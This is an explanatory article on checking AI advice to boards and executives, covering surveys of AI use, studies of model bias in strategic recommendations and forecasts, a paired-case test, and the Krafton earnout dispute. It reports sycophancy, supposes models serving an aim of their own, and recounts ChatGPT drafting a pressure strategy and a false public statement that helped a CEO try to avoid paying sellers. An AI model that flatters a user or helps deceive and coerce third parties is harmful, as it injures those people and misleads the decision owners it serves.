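# Who checks AI advice to boards and executives: reviewing AI-generated strategy for bias, misaligned aims and catastrophic error

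## How AI advice reaches senior decisions

Executives and company directors now regularly ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems what their organisations should do. Most of these systems are large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and they can answer almost any question about strategy in fluent prose within a minute or so. An AI recommendation is an output that proposes or ranks courses of action for someone with authority to decide. An AI-generated strategy is an AI recommendation about the organisation's direction, a major commitment, or the response to a rival or a crisis. Companies have long-established ways of checking advice from people, but few of them work unchanged for advice from a program.

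### Boards, executives and the ordinary check on advice

A company's board of directors answers to its shareholders. It approves the strategy and the largest commitments, and it appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Board committees do the detailed work. An audit committee watches the accounts and often the main risks, while others deal with pay and the choice of new directors. The executives run the business and bring proposals to the board. A risk function outside the business units tracks what could go wrong and challenges managers who take on too much risk. Internal audit examines whether the company's controls work, and it reports to the audit committee so that the managers it examines cannot set its findings aside unnoticed. Risk managers call the business, the risk function and internal audit the three lines.

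*How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) describes boards as part-time bodies that meet periodically and rely on the information management presents. Most advice therefore reaches a board second-hand, in a proposal that an executive already supports.

Directors have some protection when advice comes from people. Suppose the executives want to buy a competitor, and an investment bank puts its name to a valuation of the target. Directors can question the banker in person about which assumptions matter most and what the bank earns if the deal goes ahead. If the work was careless, the company may be able to sue. The advice may still be bad, since a banker whose fee depends on completion has a reason to support the deal, but the directors know about that interest and can allow for it.

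A chatbot will answer follow-up questions about its advice, but its explanation is also generated text and may not be a true account of how it reached the first answer. Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ points out in an interview for *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) that the law cannot hold a bot personally responsible. Responsibility stays with the decision owner, the named person who answers for a decision regardless of the advice behind it.

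### Four routes

The least visible route is an executive's private chat with a chatbot. The chief executive describes a problem, reads the reply and goes into the next meeting with a view. The head of the South Korean games publisher Krafton consulted ChatGPT in this way when he wanted to avoid a payment to the sellers of a studio. Only the executive knows that AI was involved, unless the chat runs through a company account that someone monitors. Directors can object to the resulting proposal, but they do not know to ask about the AI advice behind it. Korn Ferry's *Is AI or the CEO Making Decisions?* argues that the more a chief executive uses AI, the harder it is for directors to tell whether the system informed the decision or in effect made it. The article also warns of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, which matters most when nobody else is in the conversation. Korn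 Ferry sells advice to boards, and the article presents its consultants' opinions without measuring how often this happens.

An executive's chat with an AI tool leaves a record. *Faster, Smarter, Safer?* (2026), a guide for boards from the British law firm Lewis Silkin, advises that the tool's output is almost certainly a document that a company may have to disclose in litigation, and that legal privilege is very unlikely to cover it. The first outsider to read the chat may therefore be an opposing lawyer, long after the decision was made.

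Directors also use AI chatbots privately. In Corporate Board Member's *A Pulse Check On AI In The Boardroom*, Keith Enright of the law firm Gibson Dunn describes directors who might put a 700-page board packet into ChatGPT and ask for five pages to read on the plane. He worries about confidentiality. A summary is also selective, even if it is not strictly a recommendation, and a director who reads only those five pages cannot weigh an option they leave out.

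AI advice can also arrive inside a board paper, the written proposal that management circulates before a meeting. A finance team might have a model draft the list of options or the paragraph on risks, and then edit the result. Some companies also use agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks) to pull information from across the business into a report. The people who drafted the paper know what the tool contributed. The executive who sponsors it may also know, and is best placed to object before it goes out. The directors receive a paper that looks like any other, so they have to ask if they want to know what AI contributed. As Lewis Silkin put it, their duties of care and independent judgement apply in full whether a finance director or a language model wrote the draft.

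A client that receives a consultant's report has a named adviser and a contract, but usually cannot tell how much of the analysis came from a model unless the contract requires the firm to say so. The people who could challenge the analysis on its merits work inside the consulting firm, above all the partner who signs the report. A board that treats the signature as proof of the partner's own judgement may give the analysis too much credit. If management and the consultant both put the question to the same model, their agreement is weak confirmation, and neither may realise it.

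Some of this work may move out of consulting firms. Brian Stafford, who runs the board-software company Diligent, told Birchall that clients were asking for AI specialists on the Middle East, sustainability and forecasting, and that he expected boards to rely less on outside advisers. A board that replaces its advisers with AI loses the consulting partner it could have questioned about the advice.

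The remaining route is an assistant that the company has approved for board use. Lloyds Banking Group is the best-known case. *The Times* reported in April 2026 that the British bank was using an AI agent to support its boardroom work. According to Birchall, it was the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, to acknowledge doing so. Directors and executives reportedly use the agent to plan agendas, analyse material before high-level meetings and reduce bias in their own decisions. According to Quinn's *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First*, the software firm Board Intelligence built the agent, and the bank has given it access to confidential material.

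Accounts differ on how much the Lloyds tool does. Quinn lists advice on cybersecurity and stronger oversight of risk and compliance among its tasks, and ScotlandIS's *Lloyds Banking Group becomes first FTSE 100 firm to bring AI into the boardroom* adds guidance on mergers and acquisitions. In June, Chandler's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) described the tool as mainly analysing and summarising documents, with mergers and cybersecurity as possible later uses. The bank itself claims the least. Nicola Putland, its corporate governance director, told Retail Banker International that Lloyds was "trialling AI tools" to prepare better for discussions. It seems safest to treat Lloyds as a case where AI is approved for preparation and strategic advice is still an ambition.

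An approved tool is the easiest to check. Everyone at the table knows about it, lawyers and risk staff can examine it before the company buys it, and the company secretary can keep its outputs. Any director can object in the meeting. Some boards even use AI to produce objections. Birchall, citing Stafford, reports that a director at one acquisitive company asks it to argue against every deal. But a shared tool can give everyone the same blind spot. Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers told Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely on something few of them understand. A few boards have even given an AI system a vote, as Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund did in 2025.

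### How common the practice is

The strongest evidence on executives comes from Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), whose working paper *Firm Data on AI* draws on survey panels at three central banks and an Australian university. Between November 2025 and January 2026 they questioned senior executives, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Asked how much they personally used AI in a typical working week, some 28% of respondents answered "not at all", 41% up to an hour, 24% one to five hours and 7% more than five, with an average of about an hour and a half. In the American and British samples, chief executives used AI more than their colleagues, and in Britain the share of non-users fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year.

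An hour and a half a week is not much, but an executive can ask an AI whether to close a factory in a few minutes. The survey question covered every kind of use, so it counted a chief executive who used AI to polish a speech the same as one who asked it for a strategy. IBM (2026) asked more directly about strategy. In its survey of 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders, conducted with Oxford Economics from February to April 2026, 64% said they were comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input. This figure measures attitudes rather than practice, "input" could mean almost anything, and IBM sells both AI and consulting.

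Estimates for directors are much further apart. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports 40%, up from 35% a year earlier. Nolen's *Board AI use rises* (2026) reports 82%, and OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) reports 92%. In Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), a survey with the Society for Corporate Governance, most respondents did not know. OnBoard and Diligent, which sponsored Nolen's figures, sell software to boards. So does Board Intelligence, whose survey appears in Pantelides's *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices* (2026).

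| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answer | Sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Directors; full survey still forthcoming in August 2026 | Use of AI in the oversight role | 40% use it | Audit and consulting |
| Nolen | 104 directors of US public companies | Use of generative AI in board work, past six months | 82% used it | Board software |
| OnBoard | 531 governance professionals, to 1 June 2026 | Use of AI for board work, past six months | 92% of directors used it | Board software |
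| Deloitte | 92 public and 14 private companies, March–April 2026 | Known use by board or committee members in meeting-related work, past six months | 71% unsure (public companies) | Audit and consulting |
| Pantelides | 405 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs; revenue above £50 million; UK, US, Nordics, Middle East | Whether the board had discussed which decisions should be human-led or AI-led | 84% had | Board software |

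Wording probably explains part of the gap. Directors may count looking up a competitor's share price as "board work" but not as part of their "oversight role", which sounds more formal. Directors who answer a software company's poll about technology may also be keener on it than most. We would give the Deloitte result more weight than its small sample suggests, because the respondents were mainly corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, who assemble the papers and keep the minutes. If 71% of them cannot say whether their directors used AI to prepare for meetings, their companies have no list of AI advice to review. Some of the use they did report may have been management's work on board materials.

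The surveys agree more closely on rules for AI than on its use. In Deloitte's sample, 51% of public companies had no board-specific policy or guidance. In Nolen's, 54% had no guidance on directors' use, and 60% of the directors in OnBoard's sat on boards with no formal AI policy. The questions differed, but in each survey at least half lacked the rules it asked about. The rules that do exist mostly concern secrecy. Only 8% of the public companies that answered Deloitte, about six of them, expected anyone to review AI outputs, check their sources or verify their accuracy.

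In the Board Intelligence survey, 49% of respondents said their board was actively reviewing which decisions should stay with humans as AI improves. Chandler reports that another 34% had discussed the matter without proposing changes and 15% had left it to management. He describes the 49% as having reached the "implementation stage" of bringing AI into board decisions, but the survey question does not support this, because a board can review which decisions to delegate to AI and choose none. Jørgensen, who repeats the 49% figure on the World Economic Forum's site, works for Board Intelligence.

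The other claim is that 66% of directors use AI while only 22% of boards govern it. Both numbers come from a 2025 poll by Diligent's research institute and the magazine *Corporate Board Member*, reported in Ciccarelli's *A pulse check on AI in the boardroom* (2026). The 66% combines directors who used generative AI regularly (10%), sometimes or for certain tasks (25%), and those who were "dabbling" (31%). The 22% comes from a different question, whether the board had adopted formal policies on AI governance, ethics or risk oversight. A company with a policy on its customer chatbot could count towards the 22% and still have no rule about what directors do with their board papers. Ciccarelli calls the poll a "focus-group style survey of a select group" and gives no sample size. Better figures for both come from the same partners' June 2026 poll (Nolen's), in which 82% had used generative AI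 and 6% reported a formal policy specific to the board.

No one has measured how often people adopt a course of action because an AI system proposed it, and the closest figures are low. When Deloitte asked about oversight work, 7% of public-company respondents, about four companies out of 61, knew of AI use on strategy. In the 2025 poll, 17% of directors who answered a question about their uses of AI chose screening mergers and acquisitions, while 50% chose meeting preparation. AI output certainly reaches senior people, but there is little evidence that it routinely sets strategy. Much of the use goes unseen, so evidence would probably be scarce whether or not it does.

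### Three faults to look for

Advice is biased when it systematically favours some options more than the facts justify. Suppose a retailer asks an AI assistant whether to buy a rival or open its own shops, and the assistant recommends buying the rival. An analyst then asks again with the rival's price doubled and the cost of new shops halved. The assistant still recommends buying the rival, and its reasons sound just as good. Nobody could have found this fault by reading only the first answer, which may have been sensible.

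Value misalignment means that the advice serves an aim other than the organisation's legitimate aims. That aim can come from the model, its supplier or the person asking. For example, a finance director whose bonus depends on this year's profit asks for a plan to raise profit, and the assistant proposes selling warehouses that the company will need in two years. The plan would raise this year's profit, but it serves the director rather than the company. A reviewer who checks only the numbers will pass it because the arithmetic is right.

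A catastrophic error is a mistake from which the organisation, or people outside it, cannot recover. Suppose a small bank faces rumours that it is short of cash and asks an AI assistant how to respond. The assistant recommends an immediate public statement but misreads a table, so the statement understates the bank's reserves by a factor of ten. Depositors withdraw their money that afternoon, and the bank fails before the correction comes out the next morning. The same mistake in an internal memo would have taken someone an hour to fix. Whether an error is catastrophic depends on the decision based on it, so a reviewer has to know what the company is about to do with the advice as well as what the advice contains.

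## Bias in strategic recommendations and how to test for it

A language model can favour one kind of strategy before it has any facts about the company. It writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns it learned from a huge collection of web pages, news stories and books. If those texts praise distinctive products far more often than cheap standard ones, the model is likely to answer almost any question about strategy with "make your product distinctive". The facts in the question also affect the prediction, but they may not be enough to change the recommendation.

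The connotations of words can bias recommendations in the same direction. "Collaboration" and "long-term" sound good in nearly any sentence, while "commoditisation" and "centralisation" rarely do. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, argue that models follow these associations and so return the answer that sounds best rather than the one that fits the company. They point out that Walmart and Costco built very large businesses on low costs, but that the internet has far more articles about unique products than about efficient supply chains. Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the models' answers and did not test it by changing what a model had learned.

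The wording of a question can also affect the recommendation. An executive who asks whether to build or buy may get a different answer from one who asks whether to buy or build.

### Seven strategic choices

Romasanta and colleagues put seven choices to leading models, each between two options:

- explore new markets or exploit the existing business
- centralise or decentralise
- favour short-term or long-term performance
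- compete with rivals or collaborate with them
- pursue radical or incremental innovation
- differentiate the product or sell a standard one at low cost, which they call commoditisation
- automate work or use technology to support the people who do it, which they call augmentation

They tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral, and GPT-5 through OpenAI's interface for programmers, averaging 50 runs per model. On most of the choices, the averages clustered towards one end of the scale. A set of models with no general preference would have produced averages near the middle. Almost every model preferred differentiation, augmentation and the long term. The models differed substantially only on whether to explore or exploit, where ChatGPT strongly favoured exploring.

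The team then tried to shift the answers, this time using only ChatGPT with GPT-5. In more than 15,000 trials they varied the wording by swapping the order of the options, telling the model that it was the manager, asking for pros and cons, and promising a reward for success. On differentiation and augmentation, no change reduced the share of fashionable answers by 2% or more. On the other five choices the answers typically moved by 22%, sometimes towards the fashionable option and sometimes away from it. Most of this movement came from the order of the options, since reversing it made the fashionable answer 19% less likely. In another 15,000 trials they added context, from a bare mention of the industry to a detailed description of the organisation, and the answers moved by 11% on average, again in both directions. It is unclear from the text whether these figures are percentage points or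 proportions of the starting level.

Romasanta and colleagues published the experiment in *Harvard Business Review*, a management magazine, and no technical paper or dataset seems to be public, so outsiders cannot examine the prompts. The article describes the commoditisation option as accepting "price-taker status", which means selling at whatever price the market sets. Few executives would choose that either, and it is a poor description of Walmart. If the models saw similar wording, some of their apparent preference for differentiation may come from the unattractive label.

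The trials with added context are also weaker evidence than they seem, because knowing that a company is a bank or a construction firm does not settle whether it should compete on price. To show that a model's recommendations don't depend on the facts, a tester has to supply facts that clearly favour one option, then facts that clearly favour the other. Romasanta and colleagues do not report doing this.

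*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a small single-author pilot replication without peer review, suggests that facts about an organisation can sometimes outweigh a model's bias. It covers 240 runs of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four strategic choices. A specific description of the organisation completely reversed GPT-4o's recommendation. The pilot also casts doubt on Romasanta and colleagues' proposed remedy of asking the model for the strongest case for the unfashionable option. Claude Sonnet failed to comply with direct instructions of this kind in 75% of runs and GPT-4o in 27.5%, though each percentage probably rests on only 40 runs.

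### The opposite preference in a simulation

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, used a harder task and found something close to the opposite lean. They had 34 models play Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation where the player runs a battery maker for up to eight years. At the start, an established battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a newer technology the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget between the two. The old product's sales eventually fall, while the new one needs several years of investment before it pays off. They changed all the names in the case because four of the six models they checked could explain how to win the original.

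They scored each run on total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. The best models, led by OpenAI's small o3-mini, beat the average of 249 Master of Business Administration (MBA) students. Later and more powerful models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below the students. These models made good profits from the old battery but spent too little on the new one. In a typical explanation, GPT-5 recommended stopping all research on the new technology because it would take too long to pay off.

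Instructing the models to focus on the new technology improved GPT-5's results only slightly. It made o3-mini's results much worse, because o3-mini overspent on the new battery and was dismissed in the simulation for making losses.

GPT-5 leaned towards the long term when it had to choose between two phrases, but towards the existing business when it had to fill in a budget. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that a bias found in a published experiment applies to the company's own questions. Allen and McDonald's result is also limited because the simulation's designers decided that the new battery could succeed, and a manager who refuses to fund an unproven technology will sometimes be right. The students were also taking a course on this kind of problem, which probably helped them.

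In the trade-off experiment, ChatGPT often recommended pursuing both options when Romasanta and colleagues let it answer freely, and they tell executives to treat such hybrids as a warning sign. But in the Back Bay Battery simulation, the best results usually came from investing in both products, with carefully chosen timing and amounts. A recommendation to do both is a problem when it does not specify what the company should give up to fund both.

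The newest models Allen and McDonald name, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, date from late 2025, and their suppliers have since released successors. Nobody appears to have published results from either experiment on those successors. They may do better, but newer models did worse in this simulation, so a company should not assume that an upgrade has removed a bias.

### Recommendations to invest in AI

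Models also seem to favour AI itself. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for five ranked suggestions on what to invest in, what to study, which career to follow and what kind of start-up to found. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and when it did, it usually ranked first. It appeared in 41% of the lists for investment questions. Nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists, and the researchers treat these figures as a measure of prominence rather than bias.

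They tested for bias using questions with recorded answers. Using US labour filings, they matched AI jobs with other jobs of the same occupation, state, industry and wage level, and asked the models to estimate the pay. The models overestimated pay by 11% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. Then the researchers changed only the job title. An AI-related title raised the predicted salary by about 10%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. All 11 models showed a bias toward AI, both on pay and when they estimated how many degrees and other qualifications AI courses and similar computing courses had awarded.

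If this pattern carries over to company decisions, a board that asks an AI model where to invest spare cash is more likely to see an AI project on the shortlist, and the figures for that project may be more generous. The researchers did not test corporate investment. They also ran the models without web search and with step-by-step reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum where possible, so a tool that looks up real salaries or returns may show a smaller effect.

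### Forecasts behind the strategy

Most strategies depend on a forecast, and a biased forecast can make a bad option look like the best one. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the past 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed shares and asked it to rank them for the following week. They repeated this for 1,283 contests that people had already entered on a forecasting website. The model put most weight on the latest returns and expected recent winners to keep winning. Share prices in the data tended to reverse over such short periods, so the model's rankings were worse than chance.

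GPT-4o was also too optimistic. In a separate test on 500 randomly chosen cases, it predicted an average monthly return of 2.0%, while the actual average was 1.1%. The range it gave for each forecast should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but did so in about 69% of cases. The most effective prompt had the model first consider research on over-reliance on recent returns, and it reduced that reliance by only about 30%.

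Share prices over one week are very different from a five-year plan, but Chen and colleagues got very similar results when they presented the same numbers as quarterly changes in cash flow, which is closer to what a finance team would supply. In a further test on the whole stock market, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like GPT-4o. All three models are now old, and the paper does not include their successors.

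*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) found similar biases when models chose how much of a product to order before demand was known. Like people, the models tended to order too little of a high-margin product and too much of a low-margin one. They also adjusted their orders to follow recent demand more strongly than people do.

A forecast can also be wrong simply because the model lacks the relevant news. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, asked ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to predict share prices and earnings six months ahead for almost 5,000 companies listed in mainland China. ChatGPT was more optimistic, with price forecasts higher by about 12.5% of the average share price. Its errors were 12% larger than DeepSeek's on prices and 68% larger on earnings.

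The gap disappeared when the researchers added summaries of two years of Chinese news to the question. It also did not appear for American companies, or for invented companies with Chinese-sounding names. A general bias in favour of Chinese business should have appeared for the invented companies too. ChatGPT's answers were most optimistic about companies whose bad news had not reached the American media, and relatively pessimistic about those whose good news had not. A company considering entering a foreign market can therefore reduce this fault by supplying local sources, but it cannot predict whether the model's answers will be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

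The documents given to a model can also bias its recommendations. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) asked 18 models for investment ratings based on 8,868 stock analysts' reports on companies. In one version they deleted the opening sentence, which contained the analyst's own rating, and in another they replaced the rating with a false one. GPT-5.1 agreed with the analyst in 87% of cases without that sentence and in 95% with it. Following a real rating can be sensible, since the analyst may have relevant knowledge, but models also moved towards the false ratings, which contradicted the rest of the report. A board paper that opens with management's preferred option could have the same effect on an AI assistant that summarises or reviews it.

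Suppliers can sway an AI model's recommendation by how they word their claims. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models chose between a well-known brand and an invented one with identical specifications. Without persuasive wording, the models kept choosing the known brand. Claims that resembled evidence, such as clinical trials or user testimonials, overturned that preference in 50% to 73% of cases, while overt sales pressure did so in only about 10% to 13%. If a procurement team gives an assistant the bidders' own brochures, the assistant may favour the bidder with the most persuasive brochure.

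*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of such errors, tested 45 models for eight biases known from human psychology, including anchoring, where the first number mentioned pulls the estimate towards it. In more than 2.8 million responses, the average share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. Larger models tended to do better. More detail in the question reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9%, but made models more likely to blame a person's character for behaviour that circumstances could explain. The newest commercial models tested were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7.

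These were short, everyday scenarios, and some of the "biased" answers are defensible. In one example, the player can take 100 coins for certain or accept a gamble worth 150 on average that could lose 50. Knipper and colleagues count taking the 100 as biased, but a company that could not survive the loss would be right to choose the sure 100.

### The reversed-facts test

These experiments can't show whether a company's own assistant is biased on that company's decisions, but the company can test this fairly simply. It writes pairs of cases in which the decisive facts support opposite choices, asks the assistant for a recommendation on each, and counts how often the recommendation changes.

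Take an invented maker of kitchen appliances that wants to know whether its assistant has a fixed preference for premium products. In the first version of one case, customers buy on price, they cannot tell the brands apart, and the company has the cheapest factory in the industry. In the second, customers will pay 30% more for a better design, the company owns the patents on that design, and its rivals have the cheaper factories. The first version favours a low-cost product and the second a premium one. The test then runs as follows:

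1. Write about 40 such pairs on decisions the company might really face. Keep the length, tone and order of the facts the same within each pair, and use plain labels such as "Option 1" for the choices.
2. Ask several experienced people, working separately, which option each version favours. Drop any pair on which they disagree. Do this before the assistant has seen the cases, so that nobody can adjust the right answers to suit the result.
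3. Put each version to the assistant in a new conversation, so that it cannot see its answer to the other version. Repeat each question several times with the options in both orders, and take the most common answer.
4. Count the pairs in which the recommendation changes in the expected direction. Record separately any that change in the wrong direction, and any answers that refuse to choose.

With five repeats in each order, 40 pairs need 800 questions. A program can send them in an afternoon, but writing the cases takes much longer.

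Suppose the recommendation changes correctly in 6 of the 40 pairs, or 15%. With so few pairs, some of that result is luck. A standard method for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate of 0.15, n is the number of pairs, 40, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 7% to 29%. The calculation has to use the number of pairs rather than the 800 answers, because repeating a question adds information about that question but not about other decisions. For the same reason, 40 near-copies of one case would make the result look more certain than it is.

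Even the top of that range is poor for cases on which experienced people all agreed, but the count alone does not show a bias. An assistant that chose at random would change its answer correctly in about 25% of pairs, which is inside the interval, and in the wrong direction just as often. The company therefore has to look at the other 34 pairs. If the assistant recommended the premium product in both versions of 31 pairs and the low-cost product in both versions of the other 3, so that it never changed in the wrong direction, random answers would almost never produce that pattern.

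| Assistant's recommendation | Cases where premium was right | Cases where low cost was right |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | 37 | 31 |
| Low cost | 3 | 9 |

The assistant was right in 37 out of 40 cases when the facts favoured a premium product, but in only 9 out of 40 when they favoured low cost. A manager who had tried it only on the premium cases would have thought it excellent.

An assistant can be right to give the same answer when some facts change, because a fact that stayed the same may matter more. If the company's lenders forbid new borrowing, the assistant should reject a debt-funded takeover however cheap the target becomes. It should also refuse to recommend bribing an official, whatever the profit. The panel's agreement in step 2 should remove most accidental cases of this kind. It also helps to include a few such pairs deliberately, because an assistant that changes its answer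 on them is too easily swayed.

The company can reuse the same cases to test whether details that should make no difference change the AI's recommendations. Based on the experiments above, it can vary the order of the options, an attractive label, or a sentence giving management's preference. It can also test the effect of including its own name. In *Exploring Bias and Flexibility in LLM Strategic Decision-Making*, Choi based six scenarios on Tesla's history and found that models chose differently when the scenarios named Tesla.

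The test has a large gap because it offers two options, while executives often ask an open question and let the assistant list the options. A biased assistant may then leave out the low-cost option without anyone noticing. The company can check for this by rewording the same paired cases as open questions and counting how often each option appears.

The interval accounts for chance in a sample of 40, but it cannot correct for cases that are easier or tidier than real decisions. The result applies only to the version of the assistant the company tested, with the same instructions and documents. A supplier can change the model without much notice, so the company should record the version and repeat the test after each update.

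### Whether people do better

Executives and consultants may follow fashion too. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, discusses the trade-off experiment alongside the book *The Big Con*, in which the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that consultants often sell little more than an impression of value. Romasanta and colleagues partly concede this when they compare a language model to a junior consultant who repeats what is popular. Their experiment cannot show that a model is worse than people, because they report no human group that answered the same questions.

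Existing comparisons between people and AI models have mixed results. The students beat GPT-5 in the battery simulation but lost to o3-mini. In Hu and Zhao's sample, analysts rated 72% of companies favourably and only 0.3% unfavourably, although about 30% deserved each rating by the researchers' measure of later returns. When the models did not have the analysts' ratings to copy, some predicted returns better than the analysts had and others worse.

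People seem much worse than GPT-4o at judging their own uncertainty. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Green, cites an earlier survey in which senior executives' ranges for future returns contained the actual result only 36% of the time. GPT-4o's ranges contained it 69% of the time, though on a different forecasting task. However, the model relied more heavily than people did on recent returns when predicting the direction of the whole stock market.

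A fair comparison would give executives, consultants and models the same paired cases and documents. An independent panel would fix the right answers beforehand. Models can see both versions of a case, but half the people should read one version and half the other, because anyone who reads both will see what the test is about. The two groups can then be compared by the share who recommend the premium product. For the invented assistant, that share was 92.5% when premium was right and 77.5% when it was wrong, a difference of 15 percentage points. If 80% of executives recommended premium when it was right and 40% when it was wrong, the difference would be 40 points, and they would be responding to the facts far better than the assistant.

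The study should also include executives who consult the model before they answer, since their forecasts may differ from those of executives or the model alone. It should record whether those who err all err in the same direction, as many companies relying on one biased model probably would. No one seems to have published such a comparison with senior executives.

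## Advice that serves the wrong aim

An AI recommendation can take account of every relevant fact and still harm the organisation because it serves the wrong goal. The reversed-facts test will not find this fault. The assistant that advised the finance director to sell the warehouses would have recommended something else if a sale would have made a loss, so it would have passed the test even though its advice served the director's interests rather than the company's.

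The wrong aim can come from four places. The person asking may want something the organisation should not do. The model may endorse a plan because that person already favours it. The supplier's interests or opinions may shape the answer, or the model may pursue an aim of its own. In the best-documented business example, a dispute over a video game, the wrong aim came from the person asking.

### Krafton and the $250 million earnout

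Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought the American studio Unknown Worlds in October 2021. It paid $500 million upfront and promised up to $250 million more as an earnout, a later payment that depends on how the business performs after the sale. In the resulting lawsuit, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, the judge, Vice Chancellor Will (2026), used internal messages and three days of testimony to reconstruct what happened next.

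The earnout depended on the studio's best four consecutive quarters of revenue before the end of 2025, though the sellers could extend the period to June 2026. Krafton owed $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, up to the $250 million limit. Revenue of about $150 million would have earned the sellers the full amount.

The formula was steep and sales after the deadline would not count, so the release date of the next game mattered a great deal. The sellers had protected themselves against delay. The contract gave the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the studio's head, Ted Gill, "operational control" of the studio, including product launches, for as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

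In May 2025 the studio was preparing to release *Subnautica 2* that August in early access, where players buy an unfinished game and help improve it. Krafton's finance team forecast an earnout of $191.8 million in its base case and $242.2 million in its best case. Krafton estimated that the studio was worth only about $93.5 million to the group.

Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the acquisition and thought the company had overpaid. He told Cleveland that the earnout could significantly reduce the studio's book value, and that he would have to answer for it. He also feared looking like a "pushover". At a review meeting a week later, some Krafton executives argued that the game was not ready. Krafton's creative director thought it would be better to go ahead that year. Thiago Oliveira, whom Krafton had assigned to support the studio, told a colleague he was starting to think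 people wanted excuses not to pay.

Kim was already considering dismissals when Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, sent him a warning on 2 June. Even if Krafton dismissed the three with cause, she wrote, it would very probably still owe the earnout once the game met its sales goal. It would also risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. (A law-firm summary by Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, credits the warning to Krafton's legal team, but the message quoted in the judgment is Park's.)

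Kim then turned to ChatGPT. He complained to Park that it was now starting to answer that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. This is its earliest answer on record, but the word "starting" suggests that earlier replies were more encouraging. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, so nobody can check.

At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim formed a task force called Project X, whose job was either to negotiate a deal on the earnout or to take over the studio. He also asked the chatbot what to do if the negotiations failed. It produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which Kim shared with Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. The main recommendations were:

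- present the dispute publicly as a matter of quality and fans' trust
- lock down the rights to publish the game and access to its code, by legal and technical means
- prepare legal arguments and keep a log of all communications
- offer key staff incentives to stay, and line up replacements for those who might leave
- combine legal and financial pressure with support, so that moderates inside the studio could push for a compromise

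Krafton followed most of this over the next month. On 10 June its lawyers sent the founders a letter demanding that they resume leading the game's development. Two days later, without telling the studio, Krafton posted a message on the studio's websites that falsely claimed the founders were considering an invitation to do so. Kim had suggested that ChatGPT draft the message. Krafton also took control of the studio's account on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, so that the studio could not release the game itself.

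The lockout forced Gill to negotiate. When the talks stalled on 27 June, Yoon told Kim that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton sent all three men termination letters and removed them from the studio's board. It replaced Gill with a part-time chief executive who had never played one of the studio's games. The new board resolved that nobody could release *Subnautica 2* without its approval.

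### The judgment and the settlement

Fortis Advisors, which represented the studio's former shareholders, sued nine days later. The only reason given in the termination letters was that the three men intended to release the game too early. Krafton later dropped this reason and argued instead that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three men had downloaded company data.

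The founders had cut back. Cleveland worked about four hours a week, mostly on a film version of the game, but he had been open about it and Krafton had accepted it. The downloads were more awkward for the sellers, since Cleveland and McGuire alone had copied more than 170,000 files. Will called the downloads wrong, but found that the men were trying to protect the studio's work during a hostile takeover, kept the files confidential and later returned them. She concluded that Krafton had looked for a pretext because it did not want to pay.

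Her judgment of 16 March 2026 reinstated Gill with full operational control, including over when to release the game. Krafton had to restore his access to Steam and could not use the studio's board to obstruct him. She did not reinstate the founders, because Gill's return was enough to restore the control the contract had promised. She also extended the earnout period to 15 September 2026, adding the 258 days Gill had been absent, and the sellers kept their option to extend it by another six months.

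She left the question of money to a second phase, in which the court would have decided whether Krafton had wrongly reduced the earnout and what damages it owed. NDTV's *Gaming CEO Uses ChatGPT To Dodge $250 Million Payout. This Happens Next* quotes a Krafton spokesperson who disagreed with the ruling and said the company was evaluating its options. There seem to be no reports of an appeal.

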